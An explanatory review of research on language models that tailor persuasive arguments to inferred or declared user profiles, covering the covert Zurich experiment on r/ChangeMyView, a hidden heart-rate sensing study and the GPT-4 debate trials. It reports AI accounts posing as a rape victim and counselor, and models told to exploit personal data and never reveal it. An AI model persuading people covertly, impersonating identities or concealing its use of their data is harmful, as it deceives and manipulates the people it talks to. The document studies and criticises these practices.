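# Personalized persuasion by language models that know or infer who they are talking to

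## What is personalized persuasion, and what was known about it before language models?

Personalized persuasion is the tailoring of a persuasive message to each person, based on what the persuader knows about them. Canvassers and salespeople adjust their pitch to what they hear in conversation, while advertisers use databases. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can now tailor written messages to anyone who types to them.

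In a hypothetical case, two people ask a chatbot whether their city should subsidize heat pumps. One has mentioned that he lives on a fixed pension, so the chatbot replies that a heat pump gives the same warmth for much less energy and that the subsidy would cover the part of the price he couldn't pay upfront. The other has mentioned a daughter with asthma, so the chatbot replies that gas boilers vent exhaust into the air her daughter breathes on the way to school, while heat pumps have no exhaust. Both replies support the subsidy but give different reasons, and neither person sees the other's reply.

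A profile is the set of facts a persuader has about a person. The man's pension is a declared attribute because he stated it; his age would be an inferred attribute if the chatbot had worked it out from his vocabulary. (Data-protection law gives "profiling" its own meaning.) Microtargeting is the use of profiles in campaigns, most often political ones, to send different messages to different people or small groups. A generic message uses no profile and is meant to persuade anyone.

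Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behavior in a specified direction. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which openly uses evidence and argument that the person can inspect, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how the person decides. Deception is manipulation that plants false beliefs. They concede that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and give the example of using facts selectively to support a case. Tailoring fits that example fairly well. Everything the pensioner read may be true, and he could check it, but it was selected based on his profile.

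### When tailoring can pay

Personalization requires that the best message differ from person to person, which is a slightly stricter condition than people responding differently to the same message. The invented numbers below show how far each message shifts support for the subsidy, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, in two groups of equal size.

| Case | Message | Savers | Parents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
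| Best message differs | Lower bills | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| | Cleaner air | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| One message wins | Lower bills | +6 | +4 | +5 |
| | Cleaner air | +3 | +2 | +2.5 |

In the upper case, sending either message to everybody moves opinion by 4 points, while sending each group the message that moves it more moves opinion by 6, so tailoring adds 2. In the lower case, tailoring adds nothing. Savers move more than parents whichever message they read, but lower bills is the better message for both groups, so even a perfectly informed persuader would send it to everybody. In general, the most tailoring can add is the average of each person's best result minus the average result of the best single message.

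Real persuaders also misjudge some people. If the persuader in the upper case sorts people correctly with probability p, the average effect is 6p + 2(1 − p), and the gain over a generic message is 4p − 2. Accuracy of 75 percent halves the gain, and accuracy of 50 percent eliminates it. The gain also shrinks when most people favor the same message. With nine savers for every parent, sending everyone the bills message yields 5.6 points, compared with 6 for perfect tailoring.

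Personalization may add little to climate campaigning. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a conjoint study, in which people judge policy packages whose features vary, and concludes that broad appeals that resonate with the majority can shift attitudes without emphasizing different points to different people.

The usual psychological explanation for why a matched message persuades is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) connects this model to tailoring. In the model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments (the central route), while others rely on cues such as a likeable speaker or the number of reasons given (the peripheral route). A message about a pensioner's own heating bill gives him a reason to read it carefully,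 which makes a strong argument more persuasive but also exposes a weak one, so the model does not predict that tailoring always helps. For somebody who is hardly reading, a match may work only as a cue that the message is for people like him.

### How researchers measure the gain

A typical experiment asks people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, shows them a message, and asks again. Ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the message, so a control group answers the same questions after reading something irrelevant. If the message's readers go from 50 to 56 and the control group goes from 50 to 51, the persuasive effect is 5 percentage points. The personalization gain is the effect of a personalized message minus the effect of a generic message by the same persuader. If the personalized message achieves 5 points and the generic one 4, the gain is 1 point. The number of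 participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a 1-point gain takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a 5-point effect.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2). Some reviews report a correlation, r, which for small effects is about half of d. For yes-or-no outcomes such as a purchase, researchers often give an odds ratio, which is the odds of buying in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio doesn't show how common the outcome is, so a ratio of 1.5 can describe a rise from 10 buyers in a hundred to about 14, or from 10 in a hundred thousand to 15.

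The choice of comparison matters more than the choice of unit. In the upper half of the table, the gain over a generic message is 2 points, but a study comparing savers who read about bills with savers who read about air would report a gain of 4. The larger figure is partly due to giving people the wrong message, which a sensible campaign would avoid.

The distortion can be much worse with real people, because a mismatched message may put them off. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, showed 1,101 American adults one of three ads for a fictional nonprofit that worked on crime and policing. The ads appealed to liberal, conservative or politically neutral goals. Their regression implies that a strongly liberal reader would rate the organization about 0.2 standard deviations higher after seeing the liberal ad than after the neutral one,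 and about 1.3 lower after seeing the conservative ad. Without the neutral ad, the experiment would have shown a matching effect of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, nearly all of it because the mismatched ad lowered the rating. Moderates liked the neutral ad best.

Random messages are also a poor baseline. The control group in Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment saw one of five ads against Joe Biden at random, and their answers were used to train a statistical model to predict which ad would work on whom. Beating random assignment shows little about tailoring, since a campaign could also do so by finding the best ad and showing it to everybody. In the lower case of the table, this would look like a gain of 1.25 points without any tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* avoids both problems by comparing a control group with people who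 read the best untargeted message, a message tailored to their true attributes, or one tailored to false attributes.

### The evidence from before language models

Health researchers ran many studies of tailoring, in which material took account of a smoker's age, beliefs about risk or past attempts to quit. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, estimated tailoring's average advantage at r = .06 to .10, or a d of about 0.1 to 0.2.

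Those figures come from the review in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), which itself studies motivational matching, a narrower technique with better results. Motivational matching fits the message to what a person wants or values, while most health tailoring uses demographics or beliefs. For example, a call for volunteers might stress networking to someone who seeks contacts and social benefit to someone with altruistic goals. Across 702 experiments with 206,482 participants, matched messages did better than their comparisons by r = .20, about d = 0.40.

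The overall figure combines every kind of comparison. The advantage was .30 over messages that conflicted with people's motives and .17 over generic messages. It also depended on how the researchers knew the motive. It averaged .22 when they induced the motive themselves, for instance by getting people to think about safety just beforehand. It averaged .17 when they measured the motive in the person and .14 when they inferred it from a proxy such as nationality. A persuader working from a profile also measures or infers motives, so these two lower averages are more relevant.

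Even r = .17 would be a substantial effect. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, it means 8 or 9 points more than a generic message achieves. Effects may be smaller elsewhere, since nearly two thirds of the experiments used students, and effects were smaller for health than for consumer topics and larger in the short term. There was little sign of publication bias overall, though statistical interactions clustered suspiciously just inside the threshold of significance. Results also varied widely. For most outcomes, the range in which a new experiment's result should fall ran from r = −.20 or lower to above .50. Matching backfires often enough that the average is a poor guide to any single campaign.

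Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested personality-matched ads outside the laboratory, on about 3.7 million Facebook users. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked, and a database of personality tests showed which likes went with which traits: "Stargate" with introversion, "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. For a British beauty retailer, the team made ads for introverts and ads for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Women who saw an ad matched to their inferred personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, or about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10, though clicks did not differ. Matching ads for a crossword app to people's openness (roughly, a taste for novelty) raised installs by a factor of 1.31, mainly among people low in openness.

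Both of those experiments compared matched ads with mismatched ones. Only the third, for a bubble-shooter game whose audience leaned introverted, compared a matched ad with the company's standard ad. Installs rose from 0.32 to 0.37 percent of the people reached when "Phew! Hard day?" replaced "Ready? FIRE!", an odds ratio of 1.15. This is the paper's closest estimate of the gain from personalization, and the smallest of its three effects on purchases or installs. Since the whole audience had the same profile, part of the gain may have come from the calmer ad being better for people of any personality. Matz and colleagues report an additional analysis suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

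A more basic objection is that the ads were not assigned to people at random, as an experiment requires. An advertising platform's algorithm shows each ad to the users most likely to respond to it. In what Braun and Schwartz (2024) call "divergent delivery", two ads in a head-to-head test go to different mixes of users, so the comparison confuses the effect of the content with the effect of the targeting. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 such tests on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's owner, and found clear imbalance between audiences. They found no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see a campaign with a randomly held-out group that saw no ads from it.

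In the crossword experiment, most of the effect came from people low in openness, and the matching ad reached 18,210 of them while the mismatched ad reached only 8,926. This gap doesn't prove that the two ads reached different sorts of people, but it makes it hard to credit the wording alone, so I would treat the Facebook results as suggestive.

People fear microtargeting most in politics, but the early evidence there was weaker. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, 34,000 people watched either current campaign ads (49 in total) or a car insurance ad as a control. The campaign ads moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, about 1 percent of its length. They moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which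 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Nobody in these experiments saw an ad made for them, so the results bear only indirectly on tailoring. But tailoring depends on differences in how people respond to ads, and the team looked for such differences. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about the same, as did people in and out of battleground states. A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, corrects eight errors, none of which changes a conclusion. After the corrections, three of the four statistical tests are still consistent with every ad having the same effect on everyone. The fourth, on candidate favorability broken down by party and state, is not. The study grouped viewers only by party and residence, which leaves open whether responses would differ more by personality or moral values.

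*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin and four colleagues, tested microtargeting in survey experiments on two policy issues. Choosing ads by a single attribute of the viewer gave an advantage. According to MIT Sloan, choosing by several at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, added nothing further. David Rand, a coauthor, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." That is a fair summary of the results for elaborate profiles, but it understates the benefit of targeting by one attribute. If one attribute provides the whole gain, a campaign has little use for thousands of data points per voter.

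Instead of tailoring ads, campaigns can test many and show everyone the winner. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 146 experiments that 51 US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. A tailored message has to outperform the winning ad from such tests, not just an average ad.

### What language models changed

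All of this work was limited by how many messages people could write. The beauty retailer had ten ads for its 3.1 million viewers, and most campaigns could only choose from a few messages that people had written in advance. Matching could therefore fail because none of the available messages suited a given person. A language model removes this limit by writing a new message for each profile at very little cost. Having more messages does not help in the lower case of the table, where one message is best for everybody. Jones and Bergen also acknowledge that models might change little if they cannot improve on the best human messages or if their output for opposing sides cancels out.

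The other change is that persuasion can be interactive. Unlike an ad, a chatbot can respond to an unexpected objection, or ask what the person cares about and build its next argument on the answer. It can therefore gather a profile and use it in the same conversation. This complicates measurement, because a chatbot with a profile may persuade better than a leaflet only because it is interactive. To isolate the effect of the profile, researchers need to compare it with the same chatbot without one. The best-known debate experiment with GPT-4 included this comparison.

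## How does a model obtain a profile, and does persuasion still work when the profile is inferred?

In most experiments on personalized persuasion, including the GPT-4 debates, participants report their age, sex, education and politics in a questionnaire, and the researchers add their answers to the model's instructions. Few people outside the laboratory would fill in such a form for someone trying to change their mind, so a persuader usually has to infer the profile, and some of the inferences will be wrong.

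### From signals to an argument

Profiling starts with signals, meaning any information that reaches the system and differs between people. Sources include public posts and the conversation itself. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5 percent of the 1.24 million messages they examined, which ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. A chatbot with memory also carries summaries of earlier conversations into later ones.

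Models that can browse the web can look up a person's social media accounts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models guessed people's traits even when the account was suspended. They were about as accurate on gender and politics as with live accounts, so they may have relied on user names or pictures. Models can also infer traits from the ads a person sees. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini guessed gender this way with 76 percent accuracy and party preference with 42 percent. Headsets and watches also provide bodily signals such as heart rate.

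A single prompt can turn these signals into a profile. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prompts a model to list a user's attributes from a conversation, with a reason and a confidence score for each. A score of 0.9 or more is for attributes the user stated outright, and a score below 0.3 is for speculative but plausible guesses. The prompt encourages guesses and asks for as many attributes as possible. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) uses a multiple-choice format for stored memories. Every five sessions, a model reads all the summaries so far and picks the most likely value for each of 24 items.

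Some of the information in a profile is present in a model before anyone asks for one. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could estimate the personality of the person being persuaded as a conversation went on. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it argues.

Zaman and Garimella tested how accurately a model can infer users' traits from text. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model from Meta, to infer the traits of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives people the wrong label or misses people it should have labeled. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

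The profile then has to reach the model that writes the argument. *Tailored to you* (2026) lists three routes that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues used in a large political trial, with profiles made up of demographics or people's initial attitudes. A system prompt puts the profile in text that precedes the conversation. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples so that it learns to respond to profiles. A personalized reward model is a separate model that scores candidate replies for a particular person, so the system can send the highest-scoring one.

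Finally, the model needs an instruction to use the profile, since the data alone may have no effect. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensed but Not Told* while preparing a persuasion study with a virtual-reality headset. They collected 63 remarks that people had made while their heart rate was elevated, and generated replies with or without the heart data and with or without an instruction to adapt to it. Four judges, who did not know how each reply had been generated, saw adaptation to the speaker's emotion in 99.6 percent of judgments when the model had both the data and the instruction. The figure was 15.1 percent with the instruction alone, 2.8 percent with the data alone and 7.1 percent with neither.

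### The covert experiment on Reddit

The best-known attempt to persuade people using profiles inferred by a language model took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich replied to posts with comments written by language models, without disclosing this. The team described its results in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

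The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the personalized condition, a separate model inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models writing the reply received these guesses along with the post. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas wrote the replies. In every condition, the system produced 16 candidate replies, another model judged them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

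| Condition | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalization gain is the difference between the top two rows, 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If the 478 posts in the results split about evenly between the conditions, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. To have a good chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points, an experiment would need something like 16,000 posts per condition. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* has the subheading "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power", which is true of the raw percentages, but they don't establish that personalization made the AI more persuasive.

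The result would have been hard to interpret even with a much larger sample. The team did not report how often the guessed attributes were right, so a small gain could mean either that the profiles were wrong or that correct ones are of little use. The generic replies could also fit the person to some extent, because people on this forum explain why they hold their view and a reply can address those reasons. The experiment therefore tested what five guessed demographic attributes add to the poster's own explanation.

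The gap between the models and the human commenters is far too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. The team commented on 1,061 posts and dropped 583 that later disappeared, and people who liked the replies may have been more likely to leave their posts up. The team's system also picked each reply from 16 drafts, which human commenters do not usually do. Finally, most human commenters are who they say they are, whereas the forum's moderators said the team's accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

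*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release. The account claimed an identity for itself in 43 percent of them and appealed to personal experience, which the models did not have, in 65 percent. The paper also reports "identity targeting" in 46 percent, but this is a poor measure of how often the models used the inferred profiles, because the coding counted, for example, a passing mention of teenagers. The released data also do not show which comments came from the personalized condition.

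The draft remained unpublished because of how the team had treated people, not because anyone had found an error in the data. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the university's ethics board had approved arguments that appealed to values, and that the researchers never sought approval for the switch to replies based on guesses about users. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, though the advice was not binding.

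The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that the company prepared legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, "of their own accord" according to a university statement quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

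The experiment is good evidence that comments by language models can persuade people who think they are arguing with a person. It does not establish whether an inferred profile helps, because the results are compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a loss in persuasiveness.

### Hidden heart-rate and pupil data

Wei and colleagues' main study used a profile that changed during the conversation. Twenty-four people wore a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil diameter. Each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen from a list covering AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media. In two of the conversations, the model received data after each turn on how much the person's heart rate and pupil diameter had varied, along with resting averages. The model was also told to infer the person's state,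 choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the headset in all four conversations, so the equipment didn't reveal when the model was receiving their data.

During the first two conversations, one with sensing and one without, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive these signals. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. The difference of 1.42 points (95 percent interval 0.66 to 2.17) is large, but the higher rating is still just below the middle of the scale.

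Participants also moved further toward the chatbot's position when sensing was on, by an extra 0.57 points on a seven-point agreement scale (0.06 to 1.07). They moved toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 percent) and 12 of 46 without (26 percent). These figures pool each participant's four conversations, including the two held after participants had learned about the sensing. They exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral.

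Halfway through the session, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. They then had two more conversations, again one with the data and one without. Participants now rated the chatbot about 1.6 points less persuasive, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Their attitudes still shifted toward the chatbot's position about as much as before. The sensing was also still hard to notice. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

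The disclosure always came at the same point, so its effect can't be separated from that of conversation order. By the third conversation, participants had also used up two of their topics and knew the routine. A sudden drop is more consistent with disclosure than with gradual fatigue, but confirming this would require making the disclosure to only a random half of the participants.

More seriously, when sensing was on, the model had both bodily data and an instruction to read the person and adapt, so either could have produced the main result. The model also asked questions less often with sensing on. On average, 68 percent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent with sensing off, and the conversations were slightly shorter. People may simply find statements more convincing than a stream of questions. A useful control would give the model the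 same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. If that version were equally persuasive, the person's own bodily data would not explain the effect.

The sample was also small and came from a university, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effect sizes. The results justify a larger study with that control, but they are weak evidence that a chatbot can use pupil and heartbeat data to decide how to argue.

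### Predicting which arguments will persuade someone

A persuader could also write several arguments and use a person's history to choose among them. This only works if the history predicts how the person will respond.

Early results with declared traits were modest. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gave models the text of online debates on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, and the demographics and beliefs of people who had voted on those debates. GPT-4 was 44 percent accurate at predicting which side a voter would take after reading the debate, or whether the voter would call it a tie. Crowdworkers were 40 percent accurate, and guessing would give 33 percent.

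In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) worked from what people had written instead. They used past discussions on r/ChangeMyView, where posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. A poster's history can run to thousands of posts, so one model first decides what to search for. If the post is about healthcare policy, it might search for signs that the poster puts individual autonomy above collective benefit. A second model summarizes the results into a short profile, and a third uses the profile to predict whether a given comment will win a delta. Park and colleagues trained the first two models by rewarding searches and profiles that led to correct predictions.

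With Llama 3.3 70B as the predictor, F1 rose from 0.33 without a profile to 0.47 with one. The real improvement is smaller than this gain suggests, because F1 depends partly on how readily a model answers yes. A measure without this problem is how often the model ranks a comment that won a delta above one that did not, where guessing would give 50 percent. By that measure, Llama improved from 65 to 68 percent with a profile, and GPT-4o mini got slightly worse.

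The comparison with demographic profiles helps explain the Zurich result. When Park and colleagues extracted demographic attributes from people's histories, the larger Llama model predicted better than with no profile, but not as well as with the trained profiles. A smaller Llama model gained essentially nothing, and GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.25 to below 0.08. Knowing a person's gender, age and location seems to help little in predicting which argument will persuade them on a particular question, and less than knowing what they value on that question.

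It is less clear that the trained profiles capture lasting facts about people. Park and colleagues scored each old post by how much it helped prediction, and the scores from the three predictor models barely agreed. If the profiles mainly described what persuades a person, the scores should have agreed more. Some of the benefit may come from wording that happens to suit a particular model. The study also didn't test newly written arguments, so it shows only a modest ability to identify persuasive comments among existing ones.

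### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose that tailoring to a correct profile adds g points to the effect of a generic message, and that tailoring to a wrong one costs l points. If the profile is correct with probability p, the average gain is pg − (1 − p)l. This is positive only when

p > l / (g + l).

In the heat-pump example from the previous section, g and l were both 2, so tailoring was worth doing whenever the persuader was right more than half the time.

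In a less favorable example with invented numbers, a chatbot tailors its argument to the reader's age bracket. Compared with a generic message, a correct guess adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 3, because 30-year-olds dislike hearing about retirement. The chatbot therefore has to guess correctly more than 60 percent of the time for tailoring to help. At 75 percent accuracy, it gains 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points, much less than the 2 points it would gain with perfect knowledge. At 50 percent, it loses half a point.

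The persuader can improve on this by tailoring only when it is fairly sure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked models to guess whether the writer of a text was a Republican or a Democrat and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident, but its F1 exceeded 0.8 where it was most confident. Suppose the chatbot in the example is right about only 55 percent of people overall, so that it would lose a quarter of a point per person on average by tailoring to everyone. If it is confident about 40 percent of them and right about 85 percent of those, it can tailor to that group, send everyone else the generic message, and gain 0.4 × (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.5 points per person on average.

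Average accuracy also doesn't show which users get the wrong message. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as people from elsewhere, often Americans or Britons. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. With errors like these, the chatbot in the example would lose the full 3 points with every older reader, even if it profiled younger readers well.

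Real values of g and l are hard to find, but the earlier experiment with ads for a policing nonprofit gives rough ones for politics. For a strongly liberal reader, g was about 0.2 standard deviations and l about 1.3, so the break-even accuracy is 1.3/1.5, or 87 percent. Lee and colleagues' best F1 from non-political Reddit posts was 0.80, and their users were active in openly partisan forums, which probably made them easier to classify than most people. On these numbers, a campaign that guessed people's politics from their non-political posts would do better to send everyone the neutral ad.

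Other mistakes may reduce persuasion very little. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten language models try to persuade simulated clients, each played by a model with a written profile. Giving the persuader the client's true profile raised its scores for persuasive effect by 18 percent on average in debates, while an inaccurate profile had little effect. That would put l near zero, and tailoring would be worthwhile at almost any accuracy. But the same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, both played the clients and scored the conversations, and it may not simulate how a person would take offense. When five people held the same debates as their simulated counterparts, the scores for persuasive effect correlated at only 0.45.

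Experiments can measure l directly by giving the persuader false profiles of real people, as *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* and a study of charitable donations did. The size of l also matters to people who withhold data to avoid targeting. Withholding data lowers p, which can make tailoring backfire if wrong guesses make messages less persuasive. If wrong guesses do not, it only reduces the persuader's gain.

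## What happened when GPT-4 debated people whose profile it had been given?

In the best-known experiment on personalized persuasion by a language model, Americans held short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received a profile of the person they were debating. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reported results for the first 820 participants. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people who took part between December 2023 and April 2024. GPT-4 with a profile was clearly more persuasive than a human without one, but it is much less certain how much of that advantage came from the profile.

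### How the debates worked

Participants stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The platform then matched each participant at random with a person or with GPT-4, and the opponent either saw these six facts or did not. It also picked one of 30 propositions and told the participant to argue for or against it, whatever they believed. The propositions fell into three groups of ten, according to how strong people's opinions on them tended to be, which makes a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Each of the four kinds of opponent took part in 150 debates. Debates between humans had two participants each, so the study had 900 participants in total (300 + 300 + 150 + 150).

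Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, four minutes to write an opening argument, and three minutes each for a rebuttal and a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether they had debated a human or an AI.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to argue its side in one or two sentences per stage. When it had a profile, the instructions also listed the six facts and marked political orientation as important. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely" to persuade this opponent, and never to reveal that it had them.

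Salvi and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent's side. If the participant had argued against the proposition, the opponent had argued for it, so the rating A stayed the same. If the participant had argued for it, the score became 6 − A. For example, someone who argued for school uniforms and went from 4 to 5 on the original scale went from 2 to 1 on the new one, a point further from the opponent.

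### What the 81 percent measures

The analysis compared each condition with debates between two humans without profiles. It took people who had started with the same rating and estimated their odds of finishing above each point on the scale. The statistical model assumes that a condition multiplies those odds by the same factor at every point:

odds(final score > a, given condition) = e^β × odds(final score > a, human without profile), for a = 1, 2, 3 or 4.

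In the working paper, β was 0.60 for GPT-4 with a profile, which gives a factor of about 1.82. The table shows the factors as percentage changes.

| Opponent | Change in odds, 900 people | Change in odds, 820 people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +81.7% (+26.3% to +161.4%) |
| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | +21.3% (−16.7% to +76.6%) |
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −17.4% (−46.1% to +26.5%) |

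Only the result for GPT-4 with a profile is statistically significant, with a published interval of +26.0 to +160.7 percent. The other two results are consistent with no difference from an ordinary human opponent.

The published abstract also gives the main result as 64.4 percent, which follows from the odds: 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The figure compares two people who start with the same opinion, one debating GPT-4 with a profile and the other debating a human. If they finish with different scores, there is a 64.4 percent chance that the one who debated GPT-4 finishes closer to the opponent's side. This leaves out ties, which are likely on a five-point scale. If 40 of 100 comparisons ended in a tie, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 and the human in about 21. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive"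 than human opponents, which is wrong. GPT-4 also did not change the minds of 64 percent of the people it debated.

The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 with a profile to a human without one, so it combines the gain from personalization with any advantage GPT-4 had anyway. Compared with GPT-4 without a profile, the odds of agreement were about 49 percent higher when it had one (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). If 30 in 100 people would end up agreeing with a human opponent, the estimates imply that 34 would agree with GPT-4 without a profile and 44 with GPT-4 if it had one.

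Even the 49 percent estimate is uncertain, because each arm had only 150 people. The working paper reports P = 0.04, which implies a 95 percent interval for the ratio from just above 1 to about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.49, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time. A replication would need nearly 300 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

The two GPT-4 arms also differed in their instructions. When GPT-4 had the six profile facts, the researchers asked it for arguments "more likely to persuade and convince", but without the facts they only told it to argue for its side. Some of the gain could therefore come from the request to be persuasive. The heart-rate study had a similar problem, because its design could not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the instructions. Testing GPT-4 with the same request but no profile would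 have shown how much the request contributed.

### How far opinions moved

In a linear model, GPT-4 with a profile had an advantage of 0.36 points over a human without one on the five-point scale, or 9 percent of the scale's length. The same gap appears in the working paper's raw averages. People who debated a human without a profile moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, while people who debated GPT-4 with a profile moved 0.14 points toward GPT-4's. In the other two conditions, people also moved away from their opponent's position on average.

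Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing their own case before seeing the other side's. If so, more than half of the 0.36 points reflects a hardening of views that occurred only with human opponents. The movement toward GPT-4's side is small enough to be chance, since with 150 people and a standard deviation of 1.18, its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.33. The experiment shows that people ended up closer to GPT-4's side than to a human opponent's, but not that GPT-4 won them over.

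The advantage was smaller, and no longer significant, on the propositions with the strongest opinions, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, an article based on an interview with Salvi. This is weak evidence that a profile is little use against firm convictions, because each group of propositions had only 50 debates per kind of opponent and the grouping was crude. The groups came from a separate survey with 20 respondents per topic, which put abortion and the death penalty in the low-strength group and school uniforms in the high-strength group. The working paper found that the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

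### Were the human opponents a fair comparison?

Many of the humans had to defend a position they did not hold, which could have made them weak opponents. But Salvi and colleagues found that human debaters were not significantly more persuasive when they agreed with their assigned side, and the estimate leaned slightly the other way. The main result also barely changed when they controlled for participants' demographics.

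The time limits are a bigger problem, especially for the finding that a profile did not help humans. Humans given a profile had four minutes to read the six facts, work out what they implied and write an opening, while everyone else had the same four minutes just to write. Salvi told Dolan that most people "don't know how to strategically tailor arguments on the fly". In EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, coauthor Robert West argues that a model should be expected to do better because it has learned from millions of online discussions. Both may be right, but a canvasser with an evening to prepare might make much better use of a profile, which this experiment didn't test.

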